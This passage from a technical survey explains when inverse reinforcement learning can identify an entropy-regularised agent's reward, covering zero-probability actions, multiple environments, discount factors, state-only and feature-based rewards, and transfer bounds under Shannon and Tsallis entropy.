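When a policy gives some actions zero probability, the Q-values can't be recovered from it, even up to a constant. With Tsallis entropy, for example, the Q-values (1, 0.5, −1) and (1, 0.5, −10) both lead to probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, though they don't differ by a constant. Strong convexity doesn't prevent this, because it ensures only that each set of Q-values leads to one policy and that the policy changes gradually with them.

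For Shannon entropy, the paper assumes that every action has positive probability. The appendix doesn't repeat this condition, although it says that deterministic greedy policies fall outside its setting. But the regulariser for q = 2 meets the appendix's conditions and can still produce a deterministic policy, as when the agent in the lift always heads for B. Observing more agents with the same reward may not help, because if none of them takes a certain action in a certain state, lowering the reward for that action there leaves all their policies optimal.

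### Missing actions in a finite sample

If an action doesn't appear in a finite set of demonstrations, an observer can't tell whether the agent never takes it or takes it only rarely. If the action's probability in a state is 3/n, the chance of not seeing it in n independent visits to that state is about 5%. After 100 visits without the action, the observer can be fairly confident that its probability is below 3%, and after 10,000 visits that it is below 0.03%.

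The assumed entropy determines what we can infer about the reward when the agent never takes some actions. The table shows the part of the advantage formula that depends on the action's own probability p, with λ = 1.

| Assumed entropy | Term | p = 3% | p = 0.03% | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | −1/√p | −5.8 | −57.7 | −∞ |
| Shannon | log p | −3.5 | −8.1 | −∞ |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | p | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0 |

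A softmax agent gives every action a positive probability, so an observer who puts an observed frequency of zero into log π wrongly infers a reward of minus infinity. Adding a small number to every count avoids the infinity but makes the answer depend on that number. With three actions and 100 visits, adding 1 to every count gives a missing action a log probability of −4.6, while adding 0.01 gives −9.2. Reporting only an upper limit on the log probability is safer, and this limit keeps falling as the number of visits without the action grows.

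Under q = 2, the formula gives nearly the same answer whether p is 0 or 3%, so a missing action causes no numerical trouble. This can be misleading, because the formula returns an ordinary-looking number even when the behaviour sets only an upper limit on the action's Q-value. More data won't help if the true probability is zero. In the earlier example, a softmax agent would take the third action, with a Q-value of −10, about once in 96,000 visits to the state, so its frequency could eventually be measured. A sparsemax agent would never take it, whether its Q-value were −10 or −1.

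The problem also affects methods that fit a reward directly. Suppose every demonstration in the lift heads for B. Under the softmax model, a larger θ always makes these demonstrations more likely, so θ has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Under the sparsemax model, the min-max loss stops falling at 1.11. In their 2026 work on policy classes, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid such infinities by assuming that the log action probabilities are bounded, which excludes policies that give any action zero probability.

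An agent may also never take an action because a rule forbids it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the example of a Shannon-regularised agent with λ = 1 and two actions that earn 0 and 2. Without restrictions, it would take the better action 88% of the time, but a safety constraint limits it to 75%. An observer who ignores the constraint infers a reward difference of log 3 ≈ 1.10, although any difference of at least 1.10 would explain the behaviour. If a rule forbade an action completely, the observer would learn nothing about its reward, not even an upper limit. A steep regulariser doesn't prevent this loss, because the rule stops the agent from choosing the probabilities it would prefer.

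### States the agent never visits

If the agent never enters a state, the observed frequency of each action there is 0/0, so log π and the Tsallis formula are both undefined. In their 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assign equal probabilities to all actions in such states and note that this choice is arbitrary. An observer who put these probabilities into either formula would get finite rewards that no observed actions support.

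Avoiding a state reveals something if the agent could have gone there. Suppose the lift gets a third button that leads to the roof, and the sparsemax agent with λ = 1 still always heads for B. The value of being in B is 15.4, and the threshold there is 14.4, so the reward for pressing the roof button in B plus 0.9 times the value of being on the roof can be at most 14.4. The roof may be unpleasant, or it may be wonderful but reaching it carries a large penalty. If no button led there, we would not have even this limit.

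A steep regulariser also removes this gap, provided that some policy can reach every state. An agent that gives every action positive probability follows every possible path with positive probability, so it reaches every state, but it may do so extremely rarely. For finite demonstrations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) therefore assume that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. This holds if the environment sometimes starts the agent in each state.

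In their 2026 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour drop the assumption for Shannon entropy and rewards built from features, since a weight learned in one state can apply in another. They show that the combinations of weights that behaviour can't identify are then the same whatever the true weights are. They leave other regularisers to future work. The result can't carry over unchanged to sparsemax, because in the lift with floors A and B, behaviour gives the exact value of θ when θ is between 0 and 1.11, but only a lower limit when θ is higher.

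## What extra information identifies the reward?

A soft-optimal agent's policy determines the reward only up to one free number v(s) for each state, so an observer needs either more equations or fewer candidate rewards. The observer can get more equations by watching the agent in a second environment, or rule out candidates by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on actions, stays the same until a deadline, or combines a few known features. In most of these cases, the observer can at best recover the reward up to a constant, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

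### The same reward in two environments

One child gains 1 per minute from the view, and another loses 0.9 each time they press red. In the first lift, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, both press red 29% of the time. After the electrician swaps the wires so that red leads up, the first child presses red 71% of the time, while the second still presses it 29%.

A child can also have both motives. If the view is worth x per minute and each press of red reduces the reward by y, the log-odds of green over red are 0.9x + y before the swap and −0.9x + y after it. A child who presses green 71% of the time before and 55% of the time after has log-odds of 0.90 and 0.20, so x = 0.39 and y = 0.55.

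Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues extends this idea to any reward. Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward and the same known λ, but different transition probabilities or discount factors. The inversion formula applies to each:

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')]

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown reward:

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s')] = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)).

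The observer knows the right-hand side, which leaves |S||A| linear equations in the 2|S| unknown values. Solving them for v₁ gives the reward.

The equations can determine the reward only up to a constant, because adding c/(1 − γ₁) to every v₁(s) and c/(1 − γ₂) to every v₂(s) leaves them satisfied and adds c to every reward. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if this shift is the only freedom the equations allow. They prove that a pair of policies from such environments either determines the reward up to a constant or is consistent with no shared reward.

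*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this definition into a test that a computer can run. The coefficients of the unknown values form a matrix with |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so a researcher can check it before collecting any behaviour. With three environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

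Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that the behaviour of an optimal agent without an entropy bonus, observed in several well-chosen environments, identifies a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale. Cao and colleagues contrast this with their own theorem, in which the agent has an entropy bonus with a known λ, so the observer also learns the scale and typically needs only two environments.

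### Two discount factors

A change in the discount factor can be enough to identify the reward, even if the environment stays the same. In the lift with the better view, three of the rewards that explain the agent's behaviour at γ = 0.9 predict different behaviour at other discount factors. The table shows how often the agent heads for floor B.

| Reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
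| 1.54 per step in B | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| −1.61 for heading for A, −0.22 for heading for B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 13.86 for going from A to B, −13.86 for going back | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

The second row never changes because its reward is λ log π, for which the future value is always zero. An agent with this reward would follow the same policy in any environment and at any discount factor, so any change in behaviour rules this reward out.

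Let D be the difference v(B) − v(A). Because the agent behaves the same way on both floors at each discount factor, the equations require D to be the same at both discount factors. The 80% and 68% chances of heading for B correspond to log-odds of 1.386 at discount factor 0.9 and 0.770 at 0.5, so (0.9 − 0.5)D = 1.386 − 0.770, which gives D = 1.54. Putting this into the inversion formula gives the reward in the first row, up to a constant.

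If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.85, the observer would divide by 0.05 instead of 0.4, so the same error in the log-odds would make the error in D eight times as large. Cao and colleagues note that the answer's stability depends on how well conditioned the linear system is. They measure this by the ratio of its largest singular value to its second-smallest, since the smallest is always zero.

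When only the discount factor differs, there is a simpler condition for identification. Any freedom left in the equations must satisfy

v₁(s) − v₂(s) = E[γ₁v₁(s') − γ₂v₂(s')] for every action.

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the function γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ must have the same expected next value whatever the agent does. If only constant functions have this property, then v₁ − v₂ is constant too, and so are v₁ and v₂. Two discount factors are therefore enough if the agent's actions affect the expected next value of every non-constant function of the state.

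Cao and colleagues also prove that two discount factors identify a quadratic reward when the agent controls a single number, like the person who halves a room's temperature error at each step. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, someone who simply likes halving the error will still do so, but someone who dislikes both discomfort and large adjustments will remove only 32% of it.

### What the experiments found

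Cao and colleagues tested two discount factors, 0.95 and 0.25, in their random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. From all six random starting points, their optimisation algorithm recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining numerical error was about a tenth as large as with one discount factor.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* reports similar results for larger problems. In all 100 trials with 18 states, 5 actions and random transition probabilities, the matrix had the required rank of 35. The next test used a 100-cell grid in which an agent moves up, down, left or right but sometimes goes to a random neighbouring cell instead. The reward depended on the cell and included penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for down and 10 for left. Changing the discount factor, or changing the probability of a random move from 0.4 to 0.2, was enough to recover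 the reward up to a constant.

These experiments start from exact policies, so they confirm the algebra but don't test how well the method works with finite data. Estimated transition probabilities are a further problem because small errors in them can change a matrix's rank. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix also has two errors. It reverses the signs of the value terms in the reward calculation, and it inverts a matrix that has no inverse because of the undetermined constant. Setting one of the values to zero corrects the second error.

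### What no change of environment can reveal

Suppose a child is happier when it is sunny, whichever floor the lift is on. Nothing the child does affects the weather, so the extra happiness adds the same amount to the return of every policy. Rewiring the lift or moving the child to a sunnier city doesn't help identify this extra happiness.

The weather is an exogenous variable, meaning that its next value depends only on its current value. The paper on multiple experts proves that if the state includes such a variable, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. The paper's first example is a windy version of the grid, where the wind pushes the agent an extra step in a random direction. Observing agents under more wind distributions narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four agents. Adding more agents did not narrow it further, and the reward was still not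 identifiable.

The other example is a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. Its 400 states combine 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of exogenous productivity. The paper compared two environments, one with more volatile productivity than the other. The matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. A separate constant for each productivity level accounts for only 19 of the 247 missing dimensions. The rest presumably remain because the environments differ only in how productivity changes.

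### Can the data show that the rewards differ?

The observer usually has more equations than are needed to find the values, and the extra ones test the assumption of a shared reward. In the lift with floors A and B, only three of the four equations can be independent. The remaining one requires the log-odds of heading for B to change by the same amount on both floors. If the log-odds fell by 0.62 on one floor and 0.10 on the other, no shared reward would fit.

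Passing this test doesn't prove that the agents have the same reward. An agent with γ = 0.9 who gets only 0.86 per step in B also heads for B 68% of the time from either floor. An observer who wrongly thinks this agent has γ = 0.5 would find a shared reward of 1.54 that fits both agents perfectly. The method therefore relies on outside evidence that the second agent is less patient rather than less keen on B. The multiple-experts paper suggests following one person through changes in their environment as an alternative to comparing different people. This makes a shared reward more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

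### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer with a single policy can make progress by assuming that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. The reward then cancels when the observer compares two actions in the same state:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b]).

Cao and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that some state-only reward explains the policy if and only if some function v satisfies these equations for every state and every pair of actions.

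In the lift with the better view, the equation on either floor is log 4 = 0.9(v(B) − v(A)), so v(B) − v(A) = 1.54. Setting v(A) = 0 and using the inversion formula gives a reward of −1.61 in A and −0.07 in B, whichever button the agent presses. Adding 1.61 to both gives 0 and 1.54, which is the original reward. Infinitely many rewards explain this agent's behaviour, but up to a constant this is the only one that doesn't depend on which button the agent presses.

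The equations determine v up to a constant exactly when the agent can influence the expected next value of every non-constant function of the state (Cao and colleagues, Corollary 3). The same condition applies with two discount factors, so when it holds, assuming a state-only reward is as informative as observing a second agent with a different discount factor.

### When are the states linked?

Suppose a child can enter a sweetshop only through a lobby, and the lobby leads nowhere else. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, subtracting 0.9 from the reward for being in the lobby and adding 1 to the reward for being in the shop doesn't change the child's choices. The child always reaches the shop one step after the lobby, so the added 1 is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the subtraction. We therefore can't tell from the child's choices whether the child strongly dislikes the lobby and loves the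 shop, or has mild feelings about both.

If the lobby had a second door to the street, how often the child used it would reveal how the child values the shop compared with the street. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state. Two states also count as linked if a chain of links connects them, as the shop and the park are when the shop is linked to the street and the street to the park. An MDP is reward-decomposable if all its states are linked. When transitions are deterministic, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the MDP is reward-decomposable.

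The condition is based on one that Fu, Luo and Levine called decomposability when they introduced AIRL. Cao and colleagues point out that the earlier version is imprecise about the role of the agent's actions and too weak under some interpretations. For example, if a lift has only one button, which leads to a random floor, all the floors are linked, but the child never has a choice and so reveals nothing.

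With random transitions, having two buttons may not be enough either. For example, in a lift with three floors, green could lead to floor 1 or 2 with equal probability, and red to floor 2 or 3 with equal probability. All three floors are linked, but the log-odds between the buttons depend only on v(1) − v(3), so we never learn the value of floor 2. For random environments, Cao and colleagues therefore also require that, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states. This gives the observer enough different averages to separate the values of the next states. If the requirement fails, the reward may still be identifiable, because equations from other states can supply the missing information. Corollary 3 gives the exact condition.

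### Testing whether a state-only reward fits

An observer can often reject the assumption of a state-only reward. With 10 states and 5 actions, the policy gives 40 independent log-odds, but v has only 9 unknown differences. In the lift with floors A and B, a state-only reward requires the log-odds of heading for B to be equal on the two floors, so none would fit an agent that headed for B 80% of the time from A and 60% from B. With 100 visits to each floor, that discrepancy would be about three standard errors.

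The person adjusting the temperature also fails the test. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for a quadratic state-only reward to exist, which in this example requires the person to remove the whole error on average. Someone who cares only about the temperature has no reason to remove less. The observed person removes only half the error, so their reward must also depend on the size of the adjustment.

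When no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. That choice is a convention, like the least-squares reward discussed earlier. A perfect fit doesn't show that the true reward ignores actions, because the policy is always consistent with other rewards that depend on the action.

### A constant reward and a known deadline

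An agent's behaviour can change as a deadline approaches, because it has less future to consider. If the reward stays the same, these changes help identify it, much as a change in the discount factor does.

Suppose the child in the lift with the better view starts on floor A and has two presses left, with no rewards after the second step. At the last press, the child therefore acts like an agent with γ = 0 and presses each button half the time. This tells the observer that the buttons themselves don't affect the reward on either floor. At the first press, the child heads for B 80% of the time. The log-odds of 1.386 must come from the discounted difference in value between being in B and being in A for the last step, so being in B is worth 1.54 more. Since the last entropy bonus is the same on both floors, the reward must also be 1.54 higher in B.

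Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for deterministic transitions. They divide it into two parts:

1. As shown earlier, the log probability of a path from a fixed starting state is its total reward minus a constant, so the agent's behaviour reveals every path's total reward up to that constant.
2. Each total is the sum of the rewards along the path. If the agent can follow enough different paths, the observer can solve these equations for the reward of each state-action pair.

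Without discounting, the second step works if the matrix that counts how often each path uses each state-action pair has rank |S||A|. It fails, for example, with a chess knight, which moves to a square of the opposite colour every time. Adding 1 to the reward on every white square raises the total reward of all paths with the same start and length by the same amount, so even unlimited observations of the knight's moves can't determine whether white squares have a higher reward than black ones.

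The difficulty is that every round trip the knight can make has an even number of moves. Kim and colleagues prove that when an agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, its reward is identifiable up to a constant for a long enough horizon if and only if the lengths of all its round trips have no common factor greater than 1. Letting the knight stay still on just one square would be enough, because this creates a round trip of length 1. For a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse in a maze values, Kim and colleagues recommend a maze in which the mouse can stay still. Their test for common factors takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, so it is practical for large mazes.

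The length of the horizon also matters. If the agent can reach every state-action pair in exactly T₀ steps from some starting pair, a horizon of 2T₀ is always long enough.

### Deadlines in a random environment

Kim and colleagues show that their result doesn't extend to all random environments. If every action leads to a completely random state, an agent with an extra reward of 10 in one state behaves exactly like an agent with no preferences. They leave the general case open, and Cao and colleagues address it in their Theorem 4.

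Let v(s) be the value of state s at the start of the last step. The policy at that step and the known reward at the end determine r(s,a) once we know v. Now choose any fixed plan of actions and work backwards through the soft Bellman equations. The value of the starting state s₀ is then

V₀(s₀) = Σ N(s)v(s) + a known number, summed over states s,

where N(s) is the discounted number of times that an agent following the plan can expect to be in state s. The known number depends on the plan, but V₀(s₀) doesn't, so every plan gives the observer another linear equation for v.

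An MDP has full action-rank if the lists of visits N for different plans span |S| dimensions. In the lift with two presses, an agent that stays in A has N(A) = 1.9 and N(B) = 0, while one that moves to B has N(A) = 1 and N(B) = 0.9. Neither list is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2, which equals the number of states. If the agent can reach every state by the last step, full action-rank is necessary and sufficient for identifying the reward up to a constant (Theorem 4). In random environments, a sufficient condition is that the lengths of the round trips have no common factor and that each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

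With a long enough horizon, the observer can test whether the reward is constant. Suppose the child has three presses instead of two. The observer can identify the reward from the last two presses and use it to predict that the child will also head for B 80% of the time at the first press. A frequency of 60% would mean that the reward changed or that some other assumption is wrong.

The method requires the observer to know what reward the agent expects at the end. Suppose the child also gets sweets worth 1.54 for finishing on floor B, but the observer doesn't know about them. At each press, the child then heads for B 80% of the time. The observer would conclude that the child enjoys pressing buttons that lead to B and gets nothing from being there.

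### Known features

Shehab and colleagues also reduce the number of candidates by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. As with feature matching, a single policy then determines the weights if no combination of the features is potential shaping. If the features are linearly independent and can produce a constant reward but no other shaping, the policy determines the weights up to a change that adds a constant to the reward.

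The multiple-experts paper gives a rank test for combining features with two environments. The test's matrix has extra columns for the d features. If the features can produce a constant reward, a rank of 2|S| + d − 1 identifies the reward up to a constant. If they can't, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies it exactly, because adding a constant would give a reward that the features can't produce.

For the investment model, the paper assumed that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of its output, the capital left after depreciation, and its investment. The matrix then had rank 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. None of the three features depends on productivity alone, so the ambiguity caused by this exogenous variable disappears.

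A small set of features makes strong predictions, which the data can contradict. With 400 states and 20 actions, one policy gives 8,000 equations in 403 unknowns. But a wrong set of features can still fit perfectly if it can express a shaped version of the true reward. In the first lift, an observer whose only feature is whether the child presses red can explain, without any error, the behaviour of a child who likes the view.

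### Sparsity and low rank

An observer who can't specify the reward's features may still expect the reward to be simple. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* considers two such assumptions, sparsity and low rank. A sparse reward has few nonzero entries or, if it varies over time, changes only a few times.

Sparsity does not always identify the reward, because the observer can always use the |S| free values to set the reward of one action in each state to zero. In the lift with floors A and B, the true reward has two zeros among its four entries. But for any two entries, some consistent reward makes both zero, so the observer has six equally sparse explanations.

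A grid of 100 cells with deterministic moves in four directions has 400 state-action pairs. A reward of 1 for each step that begins in a goal cell away from the edge is zero for 396 of them, far more than the 100 zeros that the observer can always create. Yet with γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.9 for each of the four moves into the goal explains the same behaviour and has just as many zeros. Sparsity rules out many complicated explanations in this example, but it doesn't determine whether the agent values being at the goal or arriving there.

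The same problem can arise when the reward is allowed to change once. Suppose the child with three presses heads for B 60% of the time at the first press, 80% at the second and 50% at the third. Two rewards that each change only once can explain this. In the first, being in B is always worth 1.54, but the child loses an extra 0.98 by heading for B at the first press. In the second, being in B is worth 0.45 for the first two steps and 1.54 for the last.

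Under a low-rank assumption, the reward is a table, with a row for each state and a column for each action, generated by a few patterns. A state-only reward has rank 1 because all its columns are identical. A table of rank k has k(|S| + |A| − k) free numbers. With 100 states and 4 actions, this is 103 for rank 1, 204 for rank 2 and 303 for rank 3, while the policy supplies only 300. A single policy therefore can't identify a general reward of rank 3. It supplies enough numbers for ranks 1 and 2, but that doesn't guarantee that the reward can be identified.

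Data can contradict a claim that the reward changes at most once or has rank 1, but not a rule for picking the simplest consistent reward, since there is always a simplest one. Such a rule needs support from other knowledge about the agent.

### Other forms of regularisation

Most of these results also hold for Tsallis entropy with q ≤ 1. The agent then uses every action, so the observer can replace λ log π(a|s) with the Tsallis advantage A(s,a) throughout. This changes the known side of each linear system but not the coefficients of the unknown values, so the conditions for two environments, state-only rewards, features and full action-rank stay the same. Kim and colleagues' path formula doesn't apply, because it depends on the exponential form of the softmax, but the same conclusion for deterministic environments follows from the argument based on plans of actions.

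The results of the consistency checks can depend on the entropy. For example, suppose an agent rides a lift that moves at most one floor at a time. From floor 1, it stays with probability 1/3 and goes up with probability 2/3. From floor 2, it goes down with probability 0.2 and stays or goes up with probability 0.4 each. Under Shannon entropy, both floors imply the same difference between v(2) and v(1), because the agent chooses floor 2 twice as often as floor 1 from either floor. Under Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2 and λ = 1, the Q-value of choosing floor 2 exceeds that of choosing floor 1 by 0.51 on floor 1 and 0.65 on floor 2. A state-only reward would make these gaps equal, so none fits. An observer who finds a contradiction may therefore have assumed the wrong entropy rather than the wrong kind of reward.

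For q above 1, the same methods work as long as the agent uses every action.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider a relative-entropy penalty, which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's policy from a reference policy π₀. With this penalty, the agent behaves exactly as if it had the ordinary Shannon bonus and an extra reward of λ log π₀(a|s). If π₀ is known and gives every action positive probability, the observer can subtract this extra reward and use the methods above.

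If π₀ is unknown, a habit can look like a preference. With λ = 1, a child whose habit is to press red 29% of the time behaves just like one who loses 0.9 with each press of red. Rewiring the lift doesn't help distinguish the two, because both the habit and the dislike stay with the red button.

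## Does the recovered reward predict behaviour in a new environment?

The simplest reward that explains a soft-optimal agent's policy π is λ log π(a|s). An agent with this reward would follow the same policy in every environment. To prove this, suppose that the value function V is zero in every state. Then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), whatever the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and the soft Bellman equation gives V(s) = λ log Σ π(a|s) = 0, which is consistent with the assumption. The soft Bellman equations have only one solution, so this is the true value function, and the optimal policy is again π.

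The Tsallis counterpart, the reward from Jeon and colleagues' Lemma 1, has the same defect. The agent's best return under this reward is zero in any environment, and only the old policy achieves it.

In the lift example with the better view, the agent gets a reward of 1.54 per step on floor B and heads for B with probability 0.8. If an electrician swaps the effects of the two buttons, so that "stay" moves the lift and "switch" keeps it where it is, the agent will change buttons and still head for B 80% of the time. But the reward λ log π predicts that it will keep pressing the old buttons, which now take it to B only 20% of the time.

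Other rewards that fit the old behaviour make different predictions. Let δ be the difference v(B) − v(A) that a reward implies. In the old lift, the log-odds of heading for B were 1.386. Of this, 0.9δ came from the value of being in B, and the remaining 1.386 − 0.9δ from liking the button that led there. After the exchange, liking that button favours A instead, so the predicted log-odds of heading for B are 0.9δ − (1.386 − 0.9δ) = 1.8δ − 1.386. Here are the predictions of the five rewards compared earlier.

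| Choice of reward | δ | Predicted probability of heading for B |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Staying earns 0 | −13.86 | Almost zero |
| Staying earns 0 in A and 1.54 in B (true) | 1.54 | 80% |
| Least squares, weighted by visits | 0.69 | 46% |
| Feature matching from zero | 0.69 | 46% |

### Exact transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 how much an observer must know to avoid such errors. They say that inverse reinforcement learning generalises to a set of environments if every reward that explains the agent leads to the same optimal behaviour in each of them. With a steep regulariser, it generalises to all environments close to the original, and to every level of any safety constraints, if and only if the data identify the reward up to a constant. They restated the result in 2024 for any full-dimensional set of transition probabilities, meaning a set that contains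 some environment and all sufficiently small changes to it.

The proof uses two environments near the original whose potential shaping rewards have only constants in common. A reward that differs from the true one by more than a constant therefore fails to transfer exactly to at least one of them. So exact transfer is impossible, even to nearly identical environments, if the observer has watched only one agent in one environment with several states and puts no restriction on the reward.

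But the error can be tiny. Suppose each button in the original lift does the opposite of what it should 1% of the time. The agent with the true reward now heads for B with probability 79.6%, while λ log π still predicts 80%. Following the old policy would lower the agent's total return by only 0.0006.

Constraints matter for a similar reason. In the earlier example, a safety rule limited the agent to choosing the better action 75% of the time. Once the rule is lifted, the agent will choose it 88% of the time, but a reward inferred without accounting for the rule will still predict 75%.

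### When a wrong reward almost fits

In practice, observers can only find a reward for which the agents' behaviour is nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) therefore replace exact transfer with ε-transferability. A recovered reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, the policy optimal for the recovered reward achieves a return within ε of the best possible under the true reward. These returns include entropy bonuses.

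They then show that the rank condition for identifying a reward from two environments doesn't guarantee a small ε. Their example has two states, which we can again treat as floors A and B. The true reward is 1 for each step on floor B, and both floors are equally likely starting points. The example uses λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

- In the first lift, the buttons do nothing, and the next floor is A with probability 75%.
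- In the second lift, the next floor is A with probability 25%, except that pressing the first button in A raises this by a small amount β.

The observer recovers the negative of the true reward, −1 for each step in B. This fits the first lift perfectly, because the buttons there do nothing and the agent presses them equally often whatever its reward. In the second lift with β = 0.05, the true agent presses the second button on 51.2% of its visits to A, and the negated reward predicts 48.8%. An observer needs about 1,900 visits to A for this difference to reach two standard errors, or about 49,000 if β = 0.01. Yet the rank condition holds for every β above zero, so an observer who knew the exact policies could rule out the negated reward.

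In a third lift, one button in A keeps the agent there and the other takes it to B for good. The true agent would leave A with probability 79% at each step, but an agent that the observer trains on the negated reward leaves with probability 4%. Its discounted total loss, averaged over the two starting floors, is 4.81. The paper's definition of loss multiplies this total by 1 − γ, which gives 0.48. The formula printed for this environment appears to contain a misprint, since it describes a lift in which the discounted total would be only 1.14.

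### Loss as a divergence

To explain the example, the 2024 paper first shows that an agent's loss is a Bregman divergence between its occupancy measure and the optimal one. For Shannon entropy, this loss is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's policy from the optimal policy, summed with discounting over the states the agent visits. In the lift with swapped buttons, an agent that follows λ log π heads for B with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8. The divergence is 0.83 at each step, so the agent loses 8.32 of the 16.09 it could have earned from floor A.

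Jeon and colleagues showed this for the reward in their Lemma 1. If the regulariser is steep and all policies visit every state, this also holds for every other reward that makes the same policy optimal, because those rewards differ from the one in Lemma 1 only by potential shaping.

The next step connects loss with distance between rewards. Take the difference between two rewards, subtract whatever shaping brings it closest to zero, and let d be the square root of the sum of the squares that remain. For regularisers such as Shannon entropy and Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2, an agent that optimises the wrong reward has a loss between

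½σd² and d²/(2η),

where η and σ are positive constants. The constant η measures how strongly the regulariser curves, and σ how sharply behaviour responds to a change in the reward.

The lower bound implies that if the loss in an observed environment is small, d is small there too. The upper bound uses d to limit the loss in a new environment. But d depends on the environment, because shaping depends on the transition probabilities. For the true and negated rewards, d is 0 in the first lift and 0.07 in the second with β = 0.05, but 1.51 in the third.

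### Angles between environments

In a lift with two floors and two buttons, the shaping rewards form a plane in the four-dimensional space of rewards. Any two such planes share the line of constant rewards, so the first principal angle between them is zero. The second principal angle, θ₂, is the angle at which the planes meet along that line.

With more states there are more principal angles, each the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used. A singular value decomposition computes them. The second angle is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, but unlike the rank condition, it also measures how different the environments are for learning a reward.

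In the example with β = 0.05, θ₂ is only 1.9°. Swapping the buttons of the lift with the better view gives an angle of 84°. A large change in how a lift moves doesn't always produce a large angle. If the buttons do nothing, changing the chance of going to A from 75% to 25% leaves the shaping rewards, and therefore the angle, unchanged. But for a fixed number of states and actions, if two environments have nearly the same transition probabilities, all their principal angles are small.

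Theorem 3.10 covers two agents with the same reward. If each agent's loss under the recovered reward is at most ε̂, the argument runs as follows:

1. In each environment, the lower bound on the loss puts the recovered reward within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true one, apart from shaping.
2. This gives two bands around the true reward, one along each page of the book, and the recovered reward must lie where they overlap. The furthest corner of the overlap is √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2) away, apart from a constant.
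3. The upper bound turns this distance into a loss in any new environment. The recovered reward is therefore ε-transferable to all environments with the same states and actions, with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The angle multiplies the bound by 2.2 if the bands cross at 84°, and by about 3,800 if they cross at 1.9°. With more than two agents, the observer can use the pair with the largest second angle, though the result may be loose.

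An observer with only one agent gets a weaker guarantee, which depends on the largest principal angle θ_max between the old environment and the new one. By Theorem 3.11, the loss in the new environment is at most 2/η times the larger of

2ε̂/σ and D² sin²θ_max,

where D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible. The first term shrinks with better data, but the second doesn't. For the lift that does the opposite 1% of the time, θ_max is 0.6°, so the second term is small unless D is large. For the exchanged buttons, it is nearly as large as it can be.

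### The constants for Shannon and Tsallis entropy

The constants η and σ depend on the regulariser. Corollary 3.13 works them out for Shannon entropy and for Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2 and k = 1. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, let n be the number of actions, and let R be the largest absolute reward that the observer allows. For λ below D, the guaranteed ε is

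D|S|ε̂ / (ν² sin²(θ₂/2))

times a factor that depends on the entropy. Here |S| is the number of states, and ν is a lower limit on the discounted share of time that any policy spends in any state. The factors are

- for Shannon entropy, 2H² n^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ)/λ;
- for Tsallis entropy, 4√2 H⁵ n² (2R/λ + 3√n)³/λ.

The Shannon factor is exponential in H, and the Tsallis factor is polynomial. The table gives both factors for four actions and R = λ = 1.

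| | Shannon | Tsallis, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum probability of any action, γ = 0.9 | 5 × 10^−16 | 0.00016 |
| Factor, γ = 0.9 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 4.6 × 10^9 |
| Increase in the factor if γ rises to 0.95 | 2 × 10^15 times | 32 times |

The first row explains the others. If an agent almost never takes an action, changing that action's reward hardly changes the agent's behaviour, so the recovered reward for that action can be badly wrong and still fit the observed behaviour. As an action gets worse, the probability of taking it falls much faster for a softmax agent than it does for an agent with q = 1/2.

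Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that a transferable reward is easier to recover with Tsallis entropy, but their bounds don't prove this. The bounds are sufficient conditions for the worst case, as the authors note, and one quantity can have a smaller upper bound than another without being smaller.

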